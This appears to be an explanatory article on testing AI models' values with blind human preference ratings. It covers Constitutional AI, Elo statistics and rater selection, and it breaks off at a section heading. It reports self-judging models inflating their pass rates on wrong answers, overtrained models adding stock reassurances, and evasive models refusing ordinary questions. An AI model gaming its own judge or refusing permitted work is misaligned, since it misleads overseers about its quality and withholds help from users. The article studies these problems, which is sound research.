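# Human preference ratings as a test of whether an AI model's values have improved

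## Why a model's own verdict on its values needs an outside check

In a human preference rating, a person says which of two answers from an AI model is better, or scores a single answer on a scale. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect tens of thousands of these ratings, mostly to use in training. They also use ratings to test a model after a round of training. People compare its answers from before and after, and their choices show whether they think the model got better.

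Human preference ratings matter most as a test when few people took part in the training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that this predictor scores highly. Collecting human labels is slow, so developers have handed part of the judging to AI. Self-feedback training takes this furthest by having a model, or a close copy of it, judge the answers it then learns to prefer. Such a model will usually score well by its own standard, so a high score is weak evidence that its values have improved.

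### How a model trains on its own judgments

The founding example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers wanted to make a helpful assistant harmless without asking people to label any harmful answers, so they wrote 16 principles, a "constitution", and had models apply them.

Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When they asked it how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hack. They ran four such rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random for each round, and then trained a fresh model on the rewritten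 answers.

That model then writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one principle for choosing between them. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two answers become the label. A preference model learns from these labels to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that score well.

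The feedback model was typically a separate pretrained model rather than the assistant itself, and humans still supplied all 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues also showed the finished models to crowdworkers (people without special training in the subject, paid to rate answers online), who preferred them to models trained on human harm labels. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a later method, self-rewarding language models, in which one model both writes the answers and judges them, so the assistant and its judge change together from round to round.

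Principles written by people are not enough as an outside check, because a model still has to apply them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that different language models can reach different votes from the same principles, so the text alone does not always determine the vote. Using a single feedback model makes the judgments consistent, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that people who interpret a principle differently may together cover edge cases that one model's interpretation misses.

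### A rising score can hide a blind spot

Suppose the feedback model overrates a certain kind of bad answer. Training then rewards the assistant for giving such answers, so it gives more of them and its score rises. The problem goes undetected within training because the faulty feedback model is the only measure of quality there. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained their models too long, after which the models could add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

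A model's self-judgment can be measured more precisely in school mathematics, where, unlike in ethics, the correct answers are known. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model from the Qwen3 family answer word problems and judge its own answers. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, keeping the correct solutions out of all prompts and training signals and using them only for the audit. After two rounds, the model's pass rate by its own judgment had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but its true accuracy was still about 0.20.

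The arithmetic shows where the extra passes came from. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers, and *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

With *a* stuck near 0.2, about four answers in five are wrong and the pass rate depends mostly on *f*, which training drove from 0.65 to about 0.91 as the wrong answers became more convincing. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, changing nothing else, the inflation disappeared, so the self-judgment was the cause. Adding other AI judges helped only partly. Zhou had models from three different families mark the answers and passed an answer only if all three accepted it, but after training this panel still let through about 65% of the wrong ones. Over-rewarding also seems to be a worse fault in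 a judge than under-rewarding, since *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that it damaged training more.

Zhou's main runs suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept accuracy artificially low. When reasoning was allowed, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to around 0.1. There was no inflation on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, nor in two of five runs with a Gemma model. The formula explains much of this, since the gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is accuracy, and so must be small when a model is nearly always right. This offers little reassurance about values, because nobody can compute *a* for them. Zhou's remedy is also hard to apply to values. Making the judge write its own solution before comparing cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. But this only works when the judge can solve the problem and the final answer either matches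 or doesn't, which isn't the case for advice on whether to report a friend to the police.

Other researchers have recorded similar collapses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable automatic checkers, describes a run that treated the model's majority answer as correct. The accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the reward itself kept rising. The review also reports real gains from such training on small problem sets. However, a gain is hard to tell from a collapse while it is happening. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the usual training charts don't show falling quality, so it goes undetected until someone runs a separate evaluation outside the training loop.

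All of this evidence concerns right and wrong answers, and the evidence for traits closer to values is milder. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as misanthropy and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth) in models and trained each generation on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly held steady or faded. They grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model, round after round, to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's, and this growth largely vanished when each round restarted from the original. No judge chose between answers in these experiments, so they are at best a simplified version of self-feedback. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, however, cites evidence that political bias can intensify over successive rounds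 and that models favour their own outputs.

### Improvement or shift

A value change is a lasting difference, after training, in what a model's answers favour, refuse or recommend. It is an improvement if the new answers are better by a standard fixed beforehand, and a shift if the evidence shows only that the answers differ.

Suppose a model refuses fewer questions about drug doses after training. This counts as an improvement if the model now answers legitimate questions that the developer had listed in advance as wrongly refused. But almost any change could pass if the developer reads the new answers first and then decides that openness is a virtue. The standard must also stay the same during training, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that graders may become more permissive without any gain in capability.

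Models working alone are often poor at making this distinction. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts (the standing instructions given before a conversation) and decide when to stop. The models weren't trained, but the judging was circular in the same way, because each model judged its own drafts. GPT-4o adopted 243 of the 252 drafts it wrote. It justified one revision as a "remarkable evolution", though the edit mostly changed adjectives and labels, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering".

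Stroganov then sampled revisions made under an instruction to improve, generated answers under the old and new prompts, and had the model pick the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. A choice counted only if the model made it again with the answers in the opposite order. For GPT-4o, all 20 sampled revisions were indistinguishable from their predecessors. GPT-5.1's revisions lost eight comparisons and won three, with seven undecided. Claude Opus 4.5's revisions won seven of ten. But each model was still judging its own answers, so even those wins show only that the new answers were better by the model's own standard.

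### What an outside standard has to supply

An external anchor is a standard of judgment that the training process did not produce and cannot change. The first requirement is that its judgments be independent, which means they must not feed into the training or come from the model under test or a closely related model. Zhou's hidden solutions easily meet this requirement. Human ratings meet it only partly if people gave the same kind of rating during training. In constitutional AI, the preference model learned what counts as helpful from human labels, so a later human test of helpfulness partly repeats the training signal, while a test of harmlessness is more independent of it.

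An anchor is valid if it measures the value in question rather than something that often accompanies it, such as length or a warm tone. It is reliable if the same answers get about the same verdict on another day, or from another rater of the same kind. An anchor can have either property without the other. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. Averaging more ratings reduces noise but does not remove bias.

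The outside check must also be sensitive enough to detect a change of the size that training produced. For example, a yes-or-no test for illegal advice would miss that a model had become slightly more dismissive of elderly users.

### Comparing answers in pairs

People who grade answers one at a time may each use the scale differently. Bai and colleagues caution about this with the harmfulness scores from 0 to 4 that they also used. A pairwise comparison needs no shared scale, because the rater just chooses the better of two answers to the same prompt, one from each model. Choosing is also easier than writing a good answer. Lambert observes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

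The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to the other's. If the retrained model wins 530 of 1,000 comparisons, its win rate is 53%. With many models in play a table of win rates becomes hard to read, so evaluators often fit a single number to each model, the Elo score, which comes from chess. If A leads B by *d* points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

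When *d* is 0, the fraction is 1/2. For a 22-point lead, 10^(−22/400) is about 0.881, and 1/1.881 gives 53%. For a 100-point lead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/1.562 gives 64%. A 22-point lead therefore means that raters preferred the leading model about three more times per hundred comparisons than expected by chance, though the lead may look solid on a chart.

The Elo formula is a rescaled version of the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling. Bradley-Terry gives each answer a score *r* and sets the chance that A beats B at e^(*r*A) / (e^(*r*A) + e^(*r*B)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(*r*A) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))). Elo replaces e with 10 and divides the difference in scores by 400.

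The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 500 points to every model changes nothing, and a high score against weak rivals proves little. Giving each model a single score also assumes that preferences form a consistent ranking. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, and Lambert notes that complex preferences can be circular in this way. He adds that one score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. A 64% win rate alone doesn't show which of these changed.

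### Why ask people, and why doubt them

One reason to use human ratings is that human values, unlike arithmetic, have no answer key. The nearest equivalent is what people judge on reflection, and people are the ones who can report it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three ways a rater's judgment might count. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may provide evidence about some fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have a kind of authority, as a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect because of who they are.

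Coyne is writing about ratings used for training, but the distinction also applies to ratings used as a test. Raters who merely extend the designers' views can usefully detect a model drifting from its maker's intentions, but they cannot show whether those intentions were good. Ratings treated as evidence or as an authority may offer more. Bai and colleagues also gave a simpler reason to keep people involved when they described a risk of their own method. If developers need less human feedback, they can more easily release a model that people have hardly observed.

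Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the case against in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They doubt that choosing answer A always records a rater's values, though they accept that people have values. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated, as though many had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes and expect them among raters too. Other raters form a preference on the spot, and wording can change it, as when "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. Raters may also interpret "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular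 directions. Averaging over more raters would not remove that kind of error, so it seems generous to describe human feedback as "low-bias".

The objection applies to some comparisons more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings work tolerably well when raters understand the question alike, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. They think many choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer meet these conditions. A test of values, however, needs judgments about political neutrality, harm or emotional support, which are less likely to meet them. Coyne's idea of authority partly answers the objection, since a representative body such as a legislature can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer. But legislators know they are making a decision, whereas a rater may click an answer just to get to the next page.

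## Setting up the before-and-after comparison

In a before-and-after test, raters compare answers from two snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The developer first has to decide what to ask the raters, which prompts to use and how to turn the raters' choices into a score. Any of these decisions can favour one snapshot, so it's safest to make them before anyone has read the answers.

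### The question and the prompts

Raters who are asked only which answer is better must each decide what counts, so Anthropic's researchers test helpfulness and harmlessness separately. But a model can then win on harmlessness by being useless. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would do no harm. The developer should either report the two scores together or ask raters about the trade-off directly, as OpenAI's researchers did in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Outside reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together when comparing models trained mainly to refuse dangerous requests with models trained to give as much help as is safe. They were much more likely to prefer the second kind.

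Researchers can also ask raters a narrower question. The raters in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) saw a profile of values and chose the answer that better preserved it, or declared a tie. This tests whether a model keeps to given values, but raters have no way to object to the values themselves.

A fixed list of prompts makes the comparison fair in one respect, because every snapshot answers the same questions. But the developer picks the list, and may pick questions on which the training was likely to help. Prompts that also appeared in training are worse still, since the model may not answer new questions as well.

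Alternatively, raters can write their own side of a live conversation. Both models answer each message, the rater picks one answer, and the conversation continues from that answer. Raters will reach topics that the developer never thought of, but the models' answers will also influence later prompts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the Anthropic paper that introduced this procedure, cautions that a weaker model may do badly early on and so affect what the rest of the conversation can be about.

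In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers compared a preference model's predictions with crowdworkers' actual choices. The predictions were far too optimistic about the later snapshots. Much of the discrepancy came from the prompts. The preference model had scored single answers at the end of old conversations that other models had helped write, whereas in the live test the two competing models had written every earlier answer. When the researchers applied the same preference model to the live conversations, a good part of the discrepancy disappeared.

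In a harmlessness test, raters usually try to provoke the model into saying something harmful, which researchers call red-teaming. The resulting score measures how the model responds to provocation, and it may be a poor guide to how the model treats an ordinary user who asks for advice about a divorce.

### Hiding the models and shuffling the answers

Raters who know which answer comes from the newer model may favour it or hold it to a higher standard. Removing the models' names may not be enough to prevent this, because models also differ in how fast their text appears on the screen. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* slowed every model to the speed of the slowest one. Colleagues of that paper's team later tested a system that wrote several answers and showed only the best. Because this delayed its text, they held back the rival's answer until both were ready.

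Style is harder to hide. If the retrained model opens every refusal with the same sentence, raters will learn to recognise the model after a few conversations. Removing this clue would require changing the very answers the test is meant to compare.

The developer also has to randomise which answer appears first. If raters with no real preference pick the left-hand answer 55% of the time, a new model that is always on the left could get a 55% win rate even though raters don't prefer its answers. Random placement doesn't stop raters from favouring the left, but it spreads the benefit evenly between the two models.

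### Instructions and choices

Raters then need instructions. Short instructions leave room for personal interpretation, but raters may not read long ones, or may follow their instincts instead. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), four people labelled each of 392 conversations and could consult a full written constitution. Three of them did not flag a conversation about piracy that the written definition covered, apparently because they felt that piracy "isn't really crime".

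Instructions also can't make people notice what they have no way to check. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. The researchers did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links.

The form of the choice matters too. Some interfaces offer a tie, while others ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* excluded comparisons from its tests when the worker was unsure. This simplifies the calculation but exaggerates the difference between two similar models. Suppose the new model wins 330 out of 1,000 comparisons, the old one wins 270, and raters are unsure about 400. Leaving out the unsure cases gives the new model a win rate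 of 55%. Counting each as half a win for each model gives 53%. Either figure is legitimate as long as the developer chose the rule in advance and reports the number of ties.

### From choices to scores

With two models, the win rate is all that anyone needs. With many, the developer looks for the set of Elo scores that makes the observed choices most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. If model A won *N*A comparisons against model B and lost *N*B, the log-probability of that record is

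−*N*A × ln(1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A)) − *N*B × ln(1 + e^(*r*A − *r*B))

where each *r* is the model's Elo score divided by about 174 (which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). The developer adds up this expression over all pairs of models and adjusts the scores until the total is as large as possible. With a single pair, the best-fitting gap is the one at which the Elo formula predicts exactly the observed win rate.

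Chess federations instead update a player's score after every game, so the score depends on the order of the games. That suits players who improve over time, but not a model snapshot, which never changes. For this reason, *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of human and AI ratings in several languages, uses the maximum-likelihood version.

Fitting all models together lets the developer compare two snapshots that were never compared directly, using their results against the same other models. This assumes that score differences add up, and often they don't quite. If A leads B by 300 points and B leads C by 300, the formula predicts that A leads C by 600, but the researchers at Anthropic expected the true lead in such a case to be smaller. It's therefore worth directly comparing the two snapshots of most interest, usually the ones from just before and just after the training in question.

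### The constitutional AI evaluation of 2022

Bai and colleagues used this procedure to test constitutional AI. Their test of 24 model snapshots used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. Crowdworkers wrote the human side of every conversation. The conversations were new but resembled those in the training data.

The 24 snapshots make 276 possible pairs. Spread evenly, the helpfulness comparisons would come to about 37 per pair, far too few to judge any pair alone. The joint fit makes them usable because it combines each snapshot's comparisons against all its opponents, on average about 856 for helpfulness and 678 for harmlessness.

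The snapshots came from models trained on human labels and from constitutional models. Some of the first group had labels for helpfulness only, and others had labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional group included one model trained only on its rewritten answers, and others that had also gone through reinforcement learning with AI feedback on harmlessness.

Crowdworkers found the fully trained constitutional models significantly more harmless than all the others. The model trained only on rewritten answers was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than the one trained on human harm labels, and it was less helpful than both. So most of the success depended on the reinforcement learning stage. The models trained on human labels became less harmless as they became more helpful, whereas the constitutional models were more harmless at any given level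 of helpfulness. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, which seemed to make the assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

This is real evidence for training on AI feedback, since the harmlessness labels came from a model and the verdict came from people.

The test was less suited to catching the stock phrases that the models picked up from overtraining. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one overtrained model called the idea false and harmful, and assured the questioner that they were "valued and worthy" exactly as they were. A rater who sees this once may find it kind, or at least prefer it to a blunter answer. The fault becomes obvious only when the same reassurance appears in most conversations, which a vote on one pair of answers doesn't capture. Bai and colleagues describe the fault using examples rather than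 win rates, and they judged their remedies the same way. The remedies were to rewrite the principles to discourage accusatory answers, draw on many principles instead of one, and make the training labels less confident. Anyone running such a test should also read a few dozen of each snapshot's answers in a row.

### A new instruction moves the standard

The researchers changed their instructions to raters between their earlier work and this evaluation. Previously, they had asked raters only to choose the more harmless answer. A reply such as "I can't answer that" does well under this rule because it is completely harmless, so the preferences collected in that period probably taught the models to be evasive. For the 2022 tests, the researchers told raters that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection.

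In the earlier work, the model trained on harm labels scored far higher on harmlessness than the helpful-only model, but under the new instruction their scores were much closer. Bai and colleagues suspect that the instruction lowered the score of the harm-trained model, which was often evasive, and raised the score of the helpful-only model, which rarely was. If they are right, much of the gap closed because of the change in standard rather than any change in the models.

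The same thing may have happened within a single training run. The harmlessness score of the model trained on harm labels fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. Yet the model kept improving on a separate measure, in which another language model predicted the harmfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that a person would give a conversation.

The new instruction may also have helped the constitutional models win, though it's hard to know how much. Their rival was trained on labels collected under the old instruction but judged under the new one, while the constitutional models came from a project that aimed to eliminate evasive answers. Part of their lead over the rival could therefore reflect a better match with the instruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also beat the helpful-only model, which the instruction probably favoured. The instruction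 was reasonable, since most people would rather hear why an assistant won't help than receive a canned refusal. But it changed what "more harmless" means in these results, because it favoured the more forthcoming of two equally harmless responses.

The researchers had also switched from workers on MTurk and Upwork to workers from Surge AI, which can affect results on its own, so the instruction may not explain the entire change. To separate the two causes, a developer could have one pool of workers rate the same snapshots, giving half the workers the old instruction and half the new. A cheaper precaution is to run a small part of every new test under the old wording. If the scores of unchanged models move, the developer knows that the test has changed.

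### Good for humanity, bad at conversation

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) returned to the question of evasiveness in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They asked whether a model could learn to behave well from little more than the principle "do what's best for humanity". They trained three large models from the same starting point on the same prompts. The first learned only from AI judgments based on the humanity principle. The second also learned from human labels for helpfulness. The third was a regular constitutional model, also trained with the helpfulness labels.

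Crowdworkers compared the models in live conversations, and were again told to prefer the less evasive answer when both were harmless. The second model was as helpful as the regular constitutional model and nearly as harmless. The first model, trained without helpfulness labels, became steadily less helpful. It still matched the regular model on harmlessness halfway through its training, but was less harmless by the end.

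The reason is clear from its answers. Asked what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, the model said that it wasn't designed to advise on complex ethical questions, recommended trusted human experts and offered to help with more basic tasks. That answer is harmless but has little content. On the automatic 0-to-4 measure, the same model scored as the most harmless of the three. Kundu and colleagues attribute the contradiction to evasiveness, because the crowdworkers were told to penalise it and the automatic measure didn't take it into account.

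So a developer could have reported that training purely on AI feedback produced either the most harmless model or the least harmless one, and cited a genuine measurement for each claim. Since neither measurement is wrong, the developer has to choose the standard first. The case also suggests that a human test is most valuable when a model's reward comes entirely from AI judgments, since people liked that model least.

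### When the difference is small

Some of the models in these earlier evaluations differed a lot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had a harder comparison to make. They invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them, and made the most widely accepted ones into a "Public" constitution. They then trained one model on it and another on the "Standard" constitution that Anthropic had written for Claude, keeping everything else the same, including the random seeds. This compares two finished models rather than one model before and after a change, but the method is the same and the control is unusually good.

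Raters compared three models: the Public model, the Standard model and Claude Instant 1.2, an existing product whose score was set to zero. They made 500 comparisons for each pair. On helpfulness, the Public model scored 6 and the Standard model 8. On harmlessness, the Public model scored 0 and the Standard model 22. (The results table labels this row "Harmfulness", but in the accompanying text a higher score is better.) Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness result "only just statistically significant" and find no significant difference in helpfulness.

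Some arithmetic shows how much weight that can bear. If raters have no preference on average, the win rate in *n* comparisons will still vary by chance around 50%. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. By the usual convention, a result counts as significant if it lies about two standard errors from 50%, so a single pair of models would need a win rate of roughly 54.4%. A 22-point Elo lead corresponds to only 53.2%, which is 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

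Huang and colleagues fitted Elo scores to the win rates among all three models, so they didn't judge the Public and Standard models in isolation. The two were each also compared with Claude Instant, and those comparisons give indirect information about the gap between them. The indirect estimate has twice the variance of the direct one because it combines two sets of comparisons. With 500 direct comparisons alone, the standard error of the gap is about 15.5 Elo points. Adding the indirect estimate multiplies that by √(2/3), reducing it to about 12.7.

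The published errors fit this calculation. Huang and colleagues give ±8.9 for each harmlessness score without defining the ±. If it means one standard error, the error of the difference is √(8.9² + 8.9²), or about 12.6. The 22-point gap is then 1.75 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, although it would pass a one-sided test of whether the Standard model was better. "Only just" therefore seems slightly generous.

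The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats all comparisons as independent. Researchers using this method typically get three to five comparisons from each conversation, and choices by the same person about the same topic tend to go the same way. If that rate held here, the 500 comparisons per pair came from perhaps 100 to 170 conversations, and they contain less information than 500 comparisons from separate conversations would. The number of comparisons a developer should plan for depends on the size of the change that matters.

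The measured 2-point gap in helpfulness is negligible, but with these errors the true gap could be as large as 27 points, or a win rate of about 54%. The test can therefore rule out only a large difference.

An automatic test did separate the two models. On BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer, the Public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which has its own principle in the Public constitution. The researchers also found differences using prompts written to bring out the contrast between the constitutions. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

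Raters who chose their own topics may seldom have raised such subjects. A difference that appears in one conversation out of fifty will hardly move an overall win rate, even if every rater who sees it has a strong opinion about it. Huang and colleagues suggest that an evaluation tailored to the constitution might have worked better. But prompts written to reveal a difference may make it look more common than it is. A sensible compromise would be to use both rater-chosen and tailored prompts and keep their scores separate. BBQ scores can't show which model has better values either, since researchers have criticised bias benchmarks for failing to capture the harm they are meant to measure.

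### Who still asks people

Some recent work on principle-based and self-feedback training still includes blind human comparison, though it often plays a smaller role than in 2022. *SHARD* (2026), for example, describes a method of self-distillation, in which a model trains on improved versions of its own answers. Three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs of answers, without knowing which model had written which, and could declare a tie. Their judgments were meant to check the AI judge that evaluated the models. On helpfulness, the AI judge agreed with the majority of the workers in 76% of cases. With only 50 pairs, that figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 64% and 88%.

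People played a larger part in OpenAI's safe-completion study. Its reviewers came from outside the company and applied their own values instead of OpenAI's safety guidelines, which kept the developer's preferred answer out of the instructions. They preferred the new models on both safety and helpfulness, which matched the automatic grader's results. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* has a particularly clean protocol, with hidden identities, random order and 60 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 500. However, it tested a system in which several AI agents work on an answer together, not a model before and after training.

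Other papers use AI judges for the comparison. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) gets its harmlessness win rates from a model told to ignore the order and length of the answers. *Statutory AI* (2026) compares critiques based on law with critiques based on a constitution, without any training, and also relies on AI judges. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) takes the Public constitution from 2024 as its standard and fits Bradley-Terry scores to 30,000 pairwise preferences, all derived from AI judges' rankings. Members of the public supplied the principles but did not judge whether the answers followed them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) instead asks people to compare two constitutions, shown in random order. Their choices can show which principles they prefer, but not whether they would like the answers of a model trained on them.

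## Choosing the raters: crowdworkers, the public or experts

A developer who uses human ratings must also choose the raters. Suppose a retrained chatbot now explains how to come off antidepressants gradually, where the old version just told users to see a doctor. Crowdworkers may prefer the new answer because it is more useful. A representative sample of the public may dislike a chatbot giving such advice at all. Psychiatrists may think the suggested schedule is too fast. All three groups could be right, because each is judging a different aspect of the answer.

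| Raters | What their preference can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | How people roughly like ordinary users react to the answers | Whether a whole population would accept them, or whether the advice is sound |
| Representative public sample | What that population accepts | Whether the advice is sound, or what other populations accept |
| Experts | Whether the advice meets a profession's standards | Whether users like it or the public accepts it |

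Only the public sample comes close to having authority in Coyne's sense, because the case for using its ratings rests on who the raters are. Experts' ratings serve as evidence, so the case for using them depends on experts being right more often than other people.

Developers have mostly used crowdworkers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that used human feedback to steer language models. Almost all of them relied on crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both. In at least 13, the authors did some of the work themselves, occasionally including the evaluation.

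Crowdworkers aren't quite ordinary users. They come for the money rather than with a problem of their own, so someone rating a conversation about divorce is usually not getting divorced. Many of them also do this sort of work all day and may rush through it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, in which 40% had completed at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

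### Who rates can change which model wins

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to find out how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited through Prolific in late 2023. They matched one sample of at least 300 people to the British census and another of at least 300 to the American census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to give each region a similar number of participants. Even the census-matched samples consist of people who signed up to a crowdwork platform, so they represent the public only approximately.

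Participants described their background and values in a survey, then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not determine the ratings.

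Their first case study found that different people raise somewhat different subjects. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and participants born in the United States asked about abortion more than those born anywhere else. So if raters write their own prompts, changing the raters also changes the questions. But people who asked almost the same thing, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the answers.

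The second case study compared the models' rankings. Cohere's Command came first overall and within each type of conversation, but it fell as low as fifth in individual regions. PaLM 2 dropped four places among Americans, Llama 2 7B dropped seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B gained seven in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people hardly separated the top ten models. PRISM had at most 900 participants outside Britain and the United States, spread over several regions, so a typical regional group can't have been much larger than those samples.

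In the third case study, the researchers let a small group choose its favourite model and then checked how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose badly. A model chosen by 100 American men suited the American public less well than one chosen by a representative 100. A group of 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than the representative group did, but non-white participants were worse off. No model could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular one in the American sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when shown alongside three random rivals.

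A larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), found that model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their ethnicity or politics. It had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, with quotas for 22 groups defined by these traits. (All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in careful recruitment.) A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in Britain, it ranked second and tenth. The groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so noise is unlikely to explain the larger differences by age.

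Petrova and colleagues also asked raters to compare the models on particular qualities, including "trust, ethics and safety". Raters declared a tie on that quality in 65% of comparisons, but declared an overall tie in only 10%. Most people apparently notice no difference in values between two models in ordinary conversations, so their overall preference must usually reflect something else.

### Why another study found almost no group differences

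Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They used a language model to write everyday dilemmas and kept 2,262 after human checks. Each dilemma offers two actions, one of which expresses a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does can either admit this fear or hide it. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 judged which action was better.

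The researchers then calculated how often each demographic group chose the action expressing the trait. English raters, American raters and everyone else each chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by at most two percentage points on any trait. The largest gap between age groups was six points, with people under 35 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41%.

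Both results can be true, partly because the raters had different tasks. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people what someone should do in a dilemma, so tone, formatting and refusals did not affect the ratings. All three affected ratings in PRISM, and refusals in particular lowered them. PRISM also invited people to discuss controversies, while the dilemmas were mostly about work, friends and money. About 93% of the dilemma ratings came from England and the United States, whereas two of PRISM's largest shifts were in Asia and Africa.

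The statistics also differ. The dilemma study averaged over hundreds of scenarios for each trait, and disagreements can cancel out in an average. Suppose younger raters favour the empathetic action 70% of the time in half the scenarios and 30% in the other half, while older raters do the reverse. Both groups average 50% even though they disagree about every scenario. Rankings can instead exaggerate disagreement, because when several models have nearly equal scores, a slight difference in taste or a small sample can move one of them several places.

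A before-and-after test asks people to compare chatbot answers, so it resembles PRISM more than the dilemma study. Equal support for empathy in England and America is therefore not a good enough reason to skip demographic quotas.

### How far experts agree

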